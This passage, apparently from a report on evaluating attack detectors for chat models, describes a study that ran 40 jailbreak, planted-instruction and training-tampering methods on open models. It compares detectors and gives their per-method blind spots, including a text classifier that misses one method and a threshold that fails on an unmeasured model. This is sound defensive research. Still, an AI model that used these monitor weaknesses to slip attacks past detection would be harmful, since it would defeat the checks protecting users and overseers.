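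A test can show only that two detectors agree on the conversations it includes. If they work differently, they could disagree as soon as attackers changed their wording. The difference in mechanism would not matter to users if the detectors always agreed. It matters because knowing how a detector works helps to predict what it will do next year. Black-box access is enough to check the published rate and to test other attacks of the same kinds, if the outsider can establish the detector's version and settings. A company that also claims a particular mechanism should let somebody inspect the detector or withdraw the claim.

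### What internal access adds

In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured what signals inside a chat model can contribute to detection. They ran 40 attack methods, five in each of eight categories, on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The methods included jailbreaks, planted instructions and tampering with a model's training. For each method and model, they recorded the model's internal state on 500 attacked inputs and on clean versions of the same tasks, which gave 100,000 pairs in total.

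Guo and colleagues used these to build a detector called MechAudit, which has two parts. One looks for patterns that resemble known attacks, and the other measures how far the model's internal state is from its usual state on harmless text. MechAudit raises an alarm if either part's score crosses its threshold. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, they left each attack method out of the training data in turn and tested the detector on that method.

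| Detector | Average detection rate on unseen methods | Rate on the worst method |
|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 81.1% | 50.4% |
| Simple classifier using internal signals | 90.7% | 0.5% |
| Classifier using short stretches of text | 92.7% | 0.0% |

MechAudit's false-positive rate was 0.70%. When Guo and colleagues left out a whole category at a time, it still caught 78.1%.

The text classifier is a real counterpart to the imagined detector that reacts to phrases. It has the best average in the table, so an outsider who replicated only the average would prefer it to MechAudit, but it misses one method completely. The evaluator could find this blind spot by reporting the detection rate for each method separately, without access to any internals. The simple classifier shows that a detector can use internal signals and still have blind spots.

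Guo and colleagues tried to assign each of 40 unseen methods to its category. They assigned 85.0% correctly using only how often the attacks succeeded and how often the models refused. Adding internal signals did not change that percentage. Internal signals alone gave 82.5%, or one fewer correct assignment.

The internal signals also did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The AUC was 0.512, hardly better than guessing. An alarm from MechAudit is evidence that someone tried an attack, but finding out whether the model complied requires a separate check of its answer.

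Guo and colleagues had full access to all five models and tested MechAudit against attackers who did not adapt to it. That access was essential. When they applied the detector to a model without measuring that model's normal internal state, and also left out the category of attack, the AUC was still 0.915 but the detection rate fell to 5.0%. Attacks still tended to score higher than harmless text, but the old threshold was wrong for that model. Outsiders therefore can't set a threshold on open models and expect it to work on a closed one.
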